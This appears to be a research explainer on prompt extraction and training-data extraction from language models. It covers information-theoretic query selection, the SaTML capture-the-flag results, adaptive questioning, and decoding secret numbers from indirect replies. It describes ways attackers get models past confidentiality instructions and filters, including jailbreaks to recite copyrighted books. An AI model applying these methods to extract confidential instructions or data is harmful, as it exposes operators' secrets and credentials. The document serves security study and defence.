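# Recovering hidden prompts and memorised text from a language model by choosing successive queries

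## What a hidden string is and how a questioner can reach it

A deployed language model can hold text that its operator does not want users to see, including a developer's instructions and passages from books and web pages that the model can reproduce because it trained on them. People who can only send messages and read the replies have recovered both kinds of text, sometimes with one request and sometimes with a long series in which they used each reply to choose the next request. Security researchers use "prompt extraction" to mean recovering the developer's instructions and "training data extraction" to mean recovering passages from the training set.

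A 2024 competition at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning, provides a very small example of the problem. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot whose instructions contained a secret code of six random letters and digits. Attacking teams could chat with it but could not see the instructions. With about 57 billion possible codes (62⁶, because the codes were case-sensitive) and only ten guesses allowed at each code, blind guessing had almost no chance of success. Defending teams had also added instructions to keep the code secret and filters to catch it in the chatbot's replies. Attackers still got past all 44 defences at least once, although only 4% of the 137,063 chats led to a correct code.

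The code is a *hidden string*, which means the exact text a questioner wants to recover, wherever the system keeps it. This one is easier to reason about than most because it is short and every possible value is equally likely. A developer's real instructions can run to thousands of words, and nobody can list everything they might say.

### How a model turns text into a reply

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The serving software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply r₁, r₂, …, r_T as a product:

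P(r₁, …, r_T | s, q) = P(r₁ | s, q) × P(r₂ | s, q, r₁) × … × P(r_T | s, q, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

q is the user's message and s is the *system prompt*, the developer's instructions, which the software places before the user's message. Both are on the same side of the bar. The next token depends on them as one run of text, and no term in the formula marks s as confidential. A model declines to repeat its system prompt because training, or the instructions themselves, made a refusal the likely continuation, and a different q can make that refusal less likely.

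A model's *context* is the tokens it receives on a given call. Its *weights* are the numbers fixed by training, and they are the same for every user. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the conversation each time. In the competition, the server sent the model the full transcript with every new message, starting with the hidden preamble, so the code was in the context for every question an attacker asked.

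The software usually adjusts the probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, then draws the next token at random according to the result. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.99, and at 2 it falls to 0.75. At 0 the software takes the most likely token. So at any temperature above zero, a questioner can ask the same thing twice and get different answers, even though the hidden string has not changed.

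### In the context or in the weights

A system prompt is in the context on every call, complete and word for word, so the questioner only has to get the model to repeat it. In this report, a *recitation* is a reply that contains the hidden string itself rather than a clue to it. A single recitation can be very long. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, immediately disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions in response to a plain request. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines prompt extraction broadly enough to cover anything in the context that a user would not normally see, and notes that the same techniques can extract documents or database rows that an application has fetched for the model to summarise.

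How much a leak matters depends on what developers put in the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, lists database credentials, access keys and internal transaction limits as things that system prompts may reveal. It advises developers to keep such data out of the system prompt and not to treat the prompt as a secret. It also notes that users can work out many of an application's rules just by using the application, even if the exact wording never leaks. Learning the rules this way is easier than recovering the string, but it is still a real loss for the developer.

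A *memorised string* is a passage of training text that the weights can reproduce word for word or nearly so. The questioner cannot assume that such a string exists, because models memorise portions of their training data but far from all of it, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The weights hold a tendency to continue certain openings in a certain way, not a stored file that can be opened. The standard research test therefore gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

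The questioner therefore usually needs part of the memorised string, such as a book's first sentence, whereas someone seeking a system prompt can start without any of its text. Failure is also harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on eleven in-copyright books and recovered a tenth of the book or less in most experiments, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two books. GPT-4.1 refused to continue one novel after the first chapter, so it is unclear how much of the rest its weights could reproduce. A model that has not memorised a passage may well continue the opening with fluent invented text, called a *confabulation*.

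### What the questioner gets to see

*Black-box access* means that a user can send text to a model and read its reply, but can't see its weights or internal states. Ordinary customers have this kind of access, and most attacks in this field assume no more. NIST notes that black-box access varies in how much control users have over generation, such as over temperature, and how much other information they receive with the text.

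The most useful extra is *token probabilities*, the model's probabilities for the next token, which some services return with the reply. Suppose a questioner asks whether the code begins with a digit, and the model answers "no". If the probability of "no" was 0.99, the model would almost always give that answer. If it was 0.55, sampling could almost as easily have produced a different one. A questioner who sees only the text cannot tell these cases apart.

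Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the model reveals, across three types of attack including system-prompt recovery. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, cut that to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. These figures are rough, and for system prompts the study counted close matches as successes. Logits are an optional field, and providers do not offer them uniformly. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, but adds that GPT-5.1 returned some anyway.

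A questioner can also see less than in a plain chat. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) study software agents whose users see only a final result, such as a button press, because the service removes the rest of the model's output. They model the visible reply as f(model output), where f discards information. The recovery method they tested did worse when they simulated such a filter.

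### Two kinds of adaptation

A *non-adaptive* questioner prepares a fixed set of queries in advance and sends them whatever comes back. This works more often than one might expect: NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of requests recovered over 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. An *adaptive* questioner chooses each query in the light of the answers to earlier ones. (Security researchers also say "adaptive attack" for an attack that someone has built to defeat a particular defence. Debenedetti and colleagues use the phrase that way, and such an attack may consist of a single message.)

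An adaptive questioner can learn two different kinds of thing from the answers, and one is information about the string. The questioner starts with all 57 billion possible codes and might ask whether the first character comes from one half of an agreed list of letters and digits. A truthful answer removes half the candidates, and the questioner then picks a question that splits the remainder. In information theory, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy, measured in bits. Thirty-six truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to leave a single code, since 2³⁶ is about 69 billion, and the model never has to state the code itself. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes this process as turning the model into a "bit-extraction oracle", with a targeted query for each bit of the secret.

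The other sort is information about the model: which requests it refuses, which it deflects, and which one finally makes it recite the hidden text. The questioner need not keep a list of candidate strings. The replies may reveal nothing about the text until one reveals all of it. A refusal is nearly useless for narrowing down candidates, but in a search for a request that works, it rules out one approach and may suggest another.

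The competition happened to separate the two quite cleanly. Before the scored round, teams could practise without limit against each defence, but the organisers filled the practice versions with random codes. Teams could therefore learn about the defence and what to ask, but not about the code they would face later. Across the practice and scored rounds, 68% of successful chats contained only one message from the attacker, so the attacker could not have narrowed down the code within the chat. Attackers could piece a code together across several chats, but this was rare in the sample the organisers checked. Some of the longer chats were also searches for a request that would work. Two of the three winning teams reported opening with harmless questions because this made the model more likely to comply later.

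Published attacks on system prompts also tend to search for requests that work. Zheng and colleagues give an automated agent 28 hand-designed types of request and a running success rate for each. The agent favours types that have worked on the target model, but gives a bonus to those it has hardly tried. It learns a policy for choosing requests. Both adaptive methods in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments likewise rework an instruction until it succeeds, although the theory in the same paper is expressed in bits of information about a target. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, survey earlier work that consists largely of handcrafted requests and automated searches for better ones.

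An attack can combine the two sorts of learning. Li and colleagues recover a prompt section by section and use each recovered section to ground the request for the next, so they learn from the replies both what the string contains and how to ask for more of it. The distinction still matters when estimating how many questions an attack needs. Narrowing takes more questions when there are more possible strings. The number of questions needed to find the right request depends mostly on how the model and its filters respond, so a prompt of several thousand tokens may take no more questions than a six-character code.

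### Related attacks with other aims

*Membership inference* means testing whether a text the questioner already has was in a model's training data. Recovery has to produce text the questioner lacks, but it can use membership inference as a step. NIST describes early work on GPT-2 in which researchers generated a large amount of output and then used membership inference to pick out the parts that came from the training set.

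*Prompt injection* exploits software that puts untrusted text in the same context as a developer's instructions, usually to override those instructions. A user who gets a billing assistant to write limericks this way may learn nothing about its system prompt. *Side-channel* attacks do seek hidden information, but they use signals around the model, such as timing, rather than the content of its replies.

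*Jailbreaking* means getting a model past the restrictions on what it may output. Nayan and colleagues note that either injection or jailbreaking can help with extraction, but that success at one of the three does not establish success at another. The book experiments support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening lines of books without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 needed one, and even after it worked, the researchers' best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered only about 4% of the novel.

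## Choosing the next question to learn the most

Some questions would rule out half of the competition's 57 billion possible codes, while others would rule out only one. To choose the first question, a questioner can use information theory to score each option by how much uncertainty its answer should remove on average.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Let S be the hidden string, and let p(s) be the probability that the questioner gives to each string s that it might be. The questioner's entropy, in bits, is then:

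H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

When N strings are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and the six-character code has log₂ 62⁶, or 35.7 bits. Entropy is lower when the questioner considers some strings more likely than others. For example, four strings have 2 bits of entropy if they are equally likely, but 1.75 bits if their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

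Each answer changes these probabilities. If the questioner asks q and receives the answer a, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

p(s | a, q) = p(s) × P(a | s, q) / P(a | q)

P(a | s, q) is the probability that the system would answer a to question q if the string were s. P(a | q) is the average of that probability over all the candidates, weighted by p(s). If the system never makes a mistake, P(a | s, q) is either 1 or 0, so the questioner rules out every string that contradicts the answer and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

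Before asking, the questioner does not know which answer will come back, and so has to average over the possibilities. *Expected information gain* is the average fall in entropy:

EIG(q) = H(S | past answers) − Σₐ P(a | q) × H(S | past answers, a)

In the earlier example of four strings with unequal probabilities, asking "Is it the most likely one?" leaves no uncertainty half the time and 1.5 bits the other half. The average uncertainty falls from 1.75 bits to 0.75, so the question provides 1 bit of information. "Is it one of the two most likely?" provides only 0.81 bits, even though it divides the list two and two. The best yes-or-no question splits the probability in half, which is the same as splitting the list in half only when all the strings are equally likely.

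The same quantity can take another form, which is easier to calculate when there are many possible strings and few possible answers:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − average over s of H(answer | s)

H(answer) is how unpredictable the answer is now. The term after the minus sign is how unpredictable it would still be if we already knew the string. With error-free answers that term is zero, so the gain is the entropy of the answer. A yes-or-no question therefore gains at most 1 bit.

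### The loop, step by step

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this score to play Twenty Questions, a game in which one player thinks of something and the other has 20 yes-or-no questions to work out what it is. A language model proposes the questions and a program scores them. In their worked example the target is a famous person, and the questioner has already learned that he is male and was born in the twentieth century. The next turn goes like this:

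1. List candidates. The model names people who fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley. The program discards any who contradict an earlier answer and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. Predict the answers. The model proposes several questions and estimates, for each candidate, how likely a "yes" would be.
3. Score the questions. The program puts these estimates into the second version of the formula.
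4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update. The program records the answer and drops the candidates it rules out, and the model suggests new ones.
6. Stop. Once a single candidate is left, the program asks whether it is the right one. A wrong guess costs a question, and play continues until the 20 have run out.

"Was this person born in Antarctica?" scores about zero because the answer is "no" for everyone on the list. In illustrative figures from Choudhury and colleagues, "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits, because its answer has 0.97 bits of entropy and only 0.17 would remain if the questioner knew who the person was. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has nearly as much entropy, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if the questioner knew who the person was, so the question scores 0.01. A questioner who looked only at how evenly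 the answers might split would rate these two questions about the same.

### The cost of finding a six-character code

For a random code, the questioner does not need a language model to list candidates or predict answers, because simple arithmetic can handle all 57 billion possible codes. If the system never makes a mistake, the number of questions needed depends on which kind of question it will answer.

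| Question the system will answer | Expected gain from the first question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the whole code? | less than a billionth of a bit | about 28 billion on average |
| Does the code start with these characters? | 0.12 bits, guessing one character | about 189 on average |
| Is this character in this half of the list? | 1 bit | 36 at most |
| What is the first character? (then the second, and so on) | 5.95 bits | 6 |
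| What is the code? | 35.7 bits | 1 |

Someone guessing whole codes will try half of them, on average, before finding the right one. A wrong guess rules out only one code out of 57 billion, so the questioner learns almost nothing from it. A login page that accepts or rejects a password allows only this kind of guess.

The questioner needs far fewer guesses if the system will confirm the start of the code. They try each of the 62 characters in the first position until the system confirms one, which takes 31.5 guesses on average, then keep that character and move on to the next position. Six positions take an average of 6 × 31.5 = 189 guesses. The code is as random as before, but the questioner can now solve each position separately, so the 62 options per position add up instead of multiplying.

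Halving does better again, needing at most 36 questions. Each character takes at most six, because six halvings can reduce 62 possible characters to one. No yes-or-no method can guarantee success with fewer than 36 questions, because 35 answers can distinguish only about 34 billion of the roughly 57 billion possible codes.

To beat 36, the questioner needs questions with more than two possible answers. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) show that, for a given number of possible answers, the most informative question divides the candidates into equal groups, and that more possible answers allow a larger gain. They tested this on a programming task in which the questioner had to work out what a user wanted some code to do. It could propose a test for the user to confirm or reject, or supply an input and ask the user for the correct output. Open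 questions like the second could be more informative, though the researchers note that they demand more effort from a human user.

The most informative question is one whose answer identifies a single candidate. For a hidden string, that question is a request to recite it, which would gain all 35.7 bits if the system complied. Suppose instead that the system complies one time in 25 and otherwise gives a refusal that doesn't depend on the code, and so reveals nothing about it. The expected gain is then 35.7 ÷ 25, or 1.4 bits, provided that the questioner can recognise a true recitation. An unreliable request for the whole code can therefore gain more than a perfect yes-or-no question, which gains at most 1 bit. A long system prompt has far more entropy than a six-character code, so the same success rate would gain far more. This may be part of the reason why published attacks on system prompts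 mostly search for a request that works.

### When it helps to adapt

The 36 halving questions do not have to be adaptive. The questioner can number the 62 characters from 0 to 61, write each number as six binary digits, and ask for every digit at every position. These questions are the same whatever the code is, so the questioner could send them all at once.

Guessing with confirmed prefixes is different because it makes sense to ask whether the code starts with "k7" only after learning that it starts with "k". A questioner who had to write all the prefix questions in advance would need at least 56 billion to be sure of identifying the code, because only questions about whole codes can distinguish codes that differ just in their last character.

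In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) prove how large this difference can get. In their model, a system holds a secret and answers queries about it, possibly with some randomness. The attacker knows how likely each secret is and how the system would respond for each one. An adaptive strategy is a tree in which each answer determines the next query. Their results hold for Shannon entropy, defined above, and for several other measures of uncertainty, such as the chance that the attacker's best guess is wrong.

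In an extreme case, one of N envelopes contains a secret bit, and every other envelope contains a slip giving the number of the envelope with the secret. An adaptive attacker opens any envelope, reads the slip and then opens the right one, so two envelopes are always enough. A non-adaptive attacker has to ignore the slips and may open N − 1 envelopes.

The gap between adaptive and fixed questioning cannot be much larger than that. Consider an adaptive strategy that asks at most l questions in any one run and uses k different questions across all its branches. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that a fixed list asking each of the k questions l times, or k × l questions in total, reveals at least as much. The list contains every sequence of questions the strategy could ask, and the order of the questions doesn't affect the final belief. If answers are error-free, repeating a question adds no information,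 so k questions are enough. They conclude that a designer whose system accepts only a few kinds of query can test it against fixed lists alone. A chatbot accepts any sentence, so k may be too large for the guarantee to be of much practical use.

Adaptive and non-adaptive attackers can learn exactly the same amount if they can ask unlimited questions. The limit depends only on which secrets give the same answers to every question. In a hospital example from the same paper, an attacker has ten anonymous patient records and wants to know which one belongs to a certain man. The attacker can ask a truthful source for the man's postcode, age and discharge date. Ten equally likely records have 3.32 bits of entropy, and the attacker gains 2.92 bits from all three answers. The attacker can't learn the remaining 0.4 bits because two pairs of patients match on all three details.

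The hospital records also show that an adaptive strategy can gain less information than well-chosen fixed questions. The paper's sample strategy asks for the postcode first, then either the age or the discharge date, depending on the answer. It gains 2.45 bits from two questions, and Boreale and Pampaloni note that it is not optimal. We can calculate from their table that asking for the age alone gains 2.52 bits, and that asking for the age and then the postcode gains the full 2.92 bits without adapting.

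These proofs assume that the system is stateless, meaning that an answer depends on the secret and the current question but not on earlier questions. A chatbot may not meet this assumption, because earlier messages in a chat stay in the context and can influence later replies. A questioner can get closer to it by starting a new chat for every question.

### Greedy choice and planning ahead

The loop described above is *greedy*. It picks the question with the largest immediate gain and ignores what that question might make possible later. This works well for the code, because a question that halves the remaining possibilities gains as much as any yes-or-no question can, and another halving question is always available after it.

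Greedy choice can also go badly wrong. Suppose there are 100 envelopes and the questioner may ask two questions. The questioner can use one of them to get a clue that gives 0.1 bits instead of opening an envelope. Opening an envelope has a 1% chance of revealing the secret bit, so its immediate gain is 0.01 bits. A greedy questioner takes the clue, then opens one envelope, and learns about 0.11 bits on average. A questioner who plans ahead opens an envelope, follows the slip and learns the whole bit.

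To plan properly, the questioner has to add up what each question gains now and what it makes possible afterwards. Boreale and Pampaloni express this as a Bellman equation, a standard tool for decisions that come in sequence. If V(n) is the most that n further questions can gain on average from the current belief, then:

V(n) = max over q of [ EIG(q) + Σₐ P(a | q) × V(n − 1) after answer a ]

V(0) is zero because nothing more can be gained when no questions are left. The calculation works back from the end of the tree to the first question. It finds the best possible plan, but the tree grows quickly. With 15 questions to choose from and two possible answers to each, there are 900 paths through two turns and more than 10²⁹ through 20. Researchers have used related searches to synthesise timing attacks automatically, but a full plan is not realistic for conversations in ordinary language.

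Even the greedy step can be intractable. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, for systems with a compact description but an enormous number of possible queries, it is NP-hard to decide whether any single query would reveal anything, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for deciding it. In practice, programs that ask questions in ordinary language pick the best of a handful of candidates.

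Greedy scoring can miss useful queries when a filter guards the target system. A message that tests which requests the filter blocks may reveal nothing about the hidden string. Its expected information gain is then zero, so a greedy questioner would never send it, even though the result might help get the model to recite the string two messages later. The questioner could include the filter's behaviour among the unknowns, so that learning about it counts as a gain, but would then need some estimate of how different filters behave.

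### Language models as questioners

Several groups have tested how well language models choose questions in Twenty Questions. The answerer in these games is cooperative, usually a second language model that knows the target and is instructed to answer truthfully. The experiments measure skill at asking questions, but they provide no direct evidence that the same methods recover secrets from a model that refuses, lies or gives vague answers.

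Kobalczyk and colleagues tested an early version with 15 animals and ten questions per game. At each turn, a model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five questions, and the program chose the question that split the list most evenly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this ranked the right animal higher among the model's guesses than asking the model to choose a question itself. The advantage was much smaller with the more capable GPT-4o-mini. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did significantly worse than treating them all as equally likely, so those probabilities were a poor guide to the right answer.

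Choudhury and colleagues tested their method on a larger scale, with six models and 300 targets divided equally among animals, celebrities and everyday things. The questioner knew the category but did not see the list of targets. They compared their method with prompting the model for a good question and with "Split", which picks the question that divides the candidates most evenly. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models after 20 questions.

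| Targets | Direct prompting | Split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 8–45% | 49–87% | 63–95% |
| Celebrities | 10–45% | 35–63% | 55–91% |
| Things | 10–34% | 12–51% | 26–64% |

BED-LLM beat direct prompting by 37.4 percentage points on average, and it did better with every model and every set of targets. It also did better when the questioner and the answerer were different models, which matters because a real questioner can only estimate how the other side will answer.

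Much of the improvement came from keeping an accurate list of candidates. With GPT-4o as the questioner, the full method found 93% of the animals. This fell to 25% when the researchers stopped filtering candidates against earlier answers and relied on the model to keep track of them. GPT-4o often named animals that contradicted earlier answers, and it became overconfident as the game went on. The scoring formula also helped, but less. Removing its second term, which penalises questions with unclear answers, lowered the success rate from 93% to 88% for animals and from 86% to 64% for celebrities. When the model chose from the same candidate questions without the formula, it found 70% of the animals and 50% of the celebrities.

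The method depends on the right answer being among the candidates the model suggests. That is plausible for an animal or a famous person. A random code would almost never appear in a short list of guesses, but a program can keep track of all possible codes without listing them. A thousand-word system prompt is harder, because its exact text will not appear in any list of guesses and no simple formula describes the set of possible prompts. Questions about features of the prompt, such as its subject, could reveal some of its rules, but recovering the exact wording would take many more questions about individual words, or getting the model to recite the prompt.

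Listing and scoring candidate questions is slow, so Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, tried to train models to ask good questions without this step. They rewarded two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, for asking questions with high expected information gain and for reaching the right answer quickly. They then tested the models on 100 animals and 100 plants that had not appeared in training.

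The training more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but raised the larger model's by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models played 25 to 36 times faster than a reimplementation of BED-LLM and beat it in two of the four comparisons. With the larger model, the reimplementation did worse on animals than the untrained model on its own, which conflicts with the consistent gains Choudhury and colleagues reported for other models. It is unclear how much of the improvement from training came from better questions, because the smaller model also learned to make specific guesses earlier in the game, and Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

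More recent models may need less help. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models update their beliefs correctly during games with 40 target animals. They compared each model with an ideal player that used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal, but combined them by Bayes' rule. They tested five open models with reasoning switched off, so that they gave probabilities without first working through the problem. By the end of the game, all five gave the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal player did.

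Three of the models could also reason at length before answering, and the gap was much smaller when they did. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, stayed mostly consistent with Bayes' rule for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues also let reasoning models handle the whole belief update without BED-LLM's fixed structure, and found that performance was comparable. They conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need this structure. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, because its probabilities were often inconsistent between conversations.

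## How noisy free-text answers raise the number of questions

The 36 halving questions find the six-character code only if every answer is correct, because the questioner discards half of the remaining codes after each answer and never reconsiders them. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 36 are right about 70% of the time. If the chance is 20%, all 36 are right about once in 3,000 attempts.

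A more careful questioner keeps every code on the list and only adjusts its probability. Bayes' rule allows this because P(a | s, q) can lie between 0 and 1. If answers are wrong 20% of the time, a "yes" multiplies the weight of every code that fits it by 0.8 and the weight of every other code by 0.2. A wrong answer then doesn't eliminate the true code, but the search takes longer.

### What an unreliable yes or no is worth

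Information theory treats an unreliable source of answers as a *noisy channel*. The true answer goes in at one end, and the questioner reads what comes out at the other, which is sometimes different. The *channel capacity*, C, is the most information, in bits, that one answer can carry about the hidden string. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability p, whichever answer is true, then:

C = 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

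Here h(p) is the term subtracted in the second version of the expected information gain formula. A question yields the full C only if it splits the probability in half.

Dividing the code's 35.7 bits by C gives roughly the smallest number of questions that can identify it almost every time.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Most that one answer can carry | Questions needed for the code |
|---|---|---|
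| 0 | 1 bit | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 bits | 39 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 68 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 bits | 129 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 bits | 1,230 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

The number of questions rises slowly at first and then very fast as the error rate approaches 0.5. Close to that point, halving the gap between the error rate and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of questions, so an error rate of 0.45 would require about 4,900. Above 0.5, the answers become useful again if the questioner knows they are usually wrong and reverses them, and an error rate of 1 then requires no more questions than an error rate of 0.

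These figures are limits, and a questioner may need many more questions in practice. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a well-designed scheme can get close to capacity with very few errors when the message is long, but his proof doesn't supply a set of questions that a chatbot would understand.

### When it helps to ask again

The obvious response to an unreliable answer is to repeat the question. Suppose that "yes" and "no" seem equally likely at first and that answers are wrong 20% of the time. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.80 after one "yes", 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. A "yes" and a "no" cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

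This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. That is plausible when they come from random sampling, because the next draw may differ. At temperature 0, however, a model will normally give the same answer every time, and even at higher temperatures it may misread the string in the same way on each attempt. If a model always repeats its first answer, right or wrong, the second and third matching answers add no information and the probability stays at 0.80.

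A real model could make both kinds of error. Suppose it occasionally errs at random and also has a settled wrong answer to one question in ten. Taking the majority answer over many repeats removes the random errors but not the settled ones. The chance that none of the 36 halving questions has a settled wrong answer is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. To catch these errors, the questioner has to ask about the same characters in a different way and hope the model doesn't make the same mistake.

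Repeating a question is also inefficient when errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.2, the first answer to a question that splits the probability evenly gives 0.28 bits of information. Asking it again gives only 0.18 bits, because the questioner already assigns one side a probability of 0.8. A new question that evenly splits the remaining probability gives another 0.28 bits, so it is better than a repeat if the model can answer it equally well. Repeats are more useful near the end of a search, when one code has most of the probability and no question can produce an even split.

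The cost of getting the whole code right 99% of the time, at the same error rate, depends on how the questioner repeats:

- Asking each of the 36 halving questions 27 times and taking the majority answer works, but takes 972 questions.
- Repeating each question adaptively, only until one answer leads the other by six, takes about ten attempts per question on average, or 360 in total.
- Getting close to 129 requires questions that overlap, so that each new answer also checks several earlier ones.

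Overlapping questions tend to be complicated. For example, a questioner might ask whether an odd number of the six characters come from the first half of the list. A language model may well get that wrong more often than a simple question about one character, and making up for the extra errors could take more questions than the overlap saves.

### What changes when the reply is free text

A chatbot may answer "yes" or "no" incorrectly, but it may also refuse, change the subject, hedge or invent something. These replies affect the number of questions needed in different ways.

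A refusal that doesn't depend on the string wastes a question but does no other harm. If a model refuses half the time and otherwise answers correctly, the capacity is 0.5 bits per question and the code takes about 72 questions. If the model replaced each refusal with a random "yes" or "no", a quarter of all its answers would be wrong. The code would then take about 190 questions, because the questioner can discard a refusal but can't tell a random answer from a real one.

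Some refusals depend on the string. If a model refuses whenever the true answer is "yes" and otherwise says "no", an attacker can infer every answer. Even a slight tendency to do this can leak information, although at a much lower rate. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* notes that the wording of a refusal might also reveal whether the model has the information.

Confabulation is more of a problem when the questioner asks for the whole string. In the earlier example, the model recited the code one time in 25 and otherwise refused, so each request gained 1.4 bits. If the model invents a random code instead of refusing, each request still gains about 1.2 bits, because random codes almost never match each other and the true code will eventually appear twice. But if it invents the same plausible code every time, that code will appear twice long before the true one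 does.

Questions about single characters are also difficult because a token often contains several characters, and the model has to work out the token's spelling to say what the third letter is. An error may come from how the model represents the token, in which case asking again would not correct it.

Free text can also carry far more information than a yes or no. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks* suggests that if the secret affects only one token of a reply, the reply carries at most roughly the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A recitation of 1,000 tokens could in theory carry a thousand times as much.

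The calculations so far assumed a known error rate. To interpret a free-text reply using Bayes' rule, the questioner needs the probability of each possible reply given each possible string, and nobody publishes these probabilities. The questioner can estimate them by putting known strings into the same model's context and studying its replies, but this only works if the practice setup resembles the real one.

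Some services do not disclose which model they use. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tried to identify the model behind such a service by comparing its replies with those of 27 candidates. Their method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time. They argue that relying on a stored set of reference replies works poorly because the same model replies differently under a different system prompt or sampling settings. A question outside the service's subject may also produce a refusal.

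Their advice on choosing questions closely matches the information gain formula. A useful question is one that each model answers consistently but different models answer differently. A request for a poem fails the first condition because a single model's replies vary widely, and a simple factual question fails the second because all the models give much the same reply. Once the questioner has identified the model, they know which one to practise on, but they have learned nothing about the hidden string.

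### How much ordinary replies revealed about a protected number

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of channel on eight commercial models. The researchers put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in the system prompt and told the model to keep it secret. The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then gave the models unrelated tasks, such as listing random numbers, and trained a smaller model, called a decoder, to work out the secret from the replies.

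The replies contained a signal because a model that is keeping a number secret tends to avoid it elsewhere. If one two-digit number hardly ever appears in long lists of supposedly random ones, it may be the secret. The decoder therefore did not need replies that discussed the secret.

A random two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy. Fairoze and colleagues reduced this to 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.09 for GPT-5.4, using the best combination of task and decoder for each model. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, more than 6.5 bits remained. The task mattered as much as the model. Requests for structured lists of numbers revealed the most, while open-ended writing and multi-turn chats revealed nothing detectable about two-digit numbers with any model.

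Longer numbers were harder to recover. The best methods recovered all four digits 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits recovered, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first digits were much easier to recover than the rest. Recovery from the two most resistant models was never better than chance with four digits or more. In the two-digit tests, giving the decoder more practice data did not help with these models either, because even a better decoder can recover very little when the capacity is close to zero.

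Fairoze and colleagues tested a method that uses the digits recovered so far to choose the next request. On four-digit numbers, it succeeded 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 44% for fixed requests. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 44% for fixed requests. The method commits to its best guess for each digit before moving on, so an early mistake affects every later request.

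The attacker needs only a few replies from the service that holds the secret, but many more to train the decoder. The attacker collects the training replies through the provider's public interface, so the operator of the target service never sees those queries. The full training set for two-digit numbers took 10,000 queries to each model. The adaptive method took 200,000 queries for four-digit numbers, which cost about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 400,000 for eight-digit numbers. The attacker can then use the trained decoder against every deployment of the same model.

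That advantage depends on how similar the deployments are. Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on replies produced under one confidentiality instruction, then tested it under that instruction and others, using two-digit numbers absent from its training data. With Claude Opus 4.6, it got 43% of digits right under the original instruction, 64% under a long formal policy and 5% under a one-line instruction. Random guessing would get 10%. The test used only ten numbers, so these percentages are rough. In the main two-digit test, the decoder had been trained on every number used in the test.

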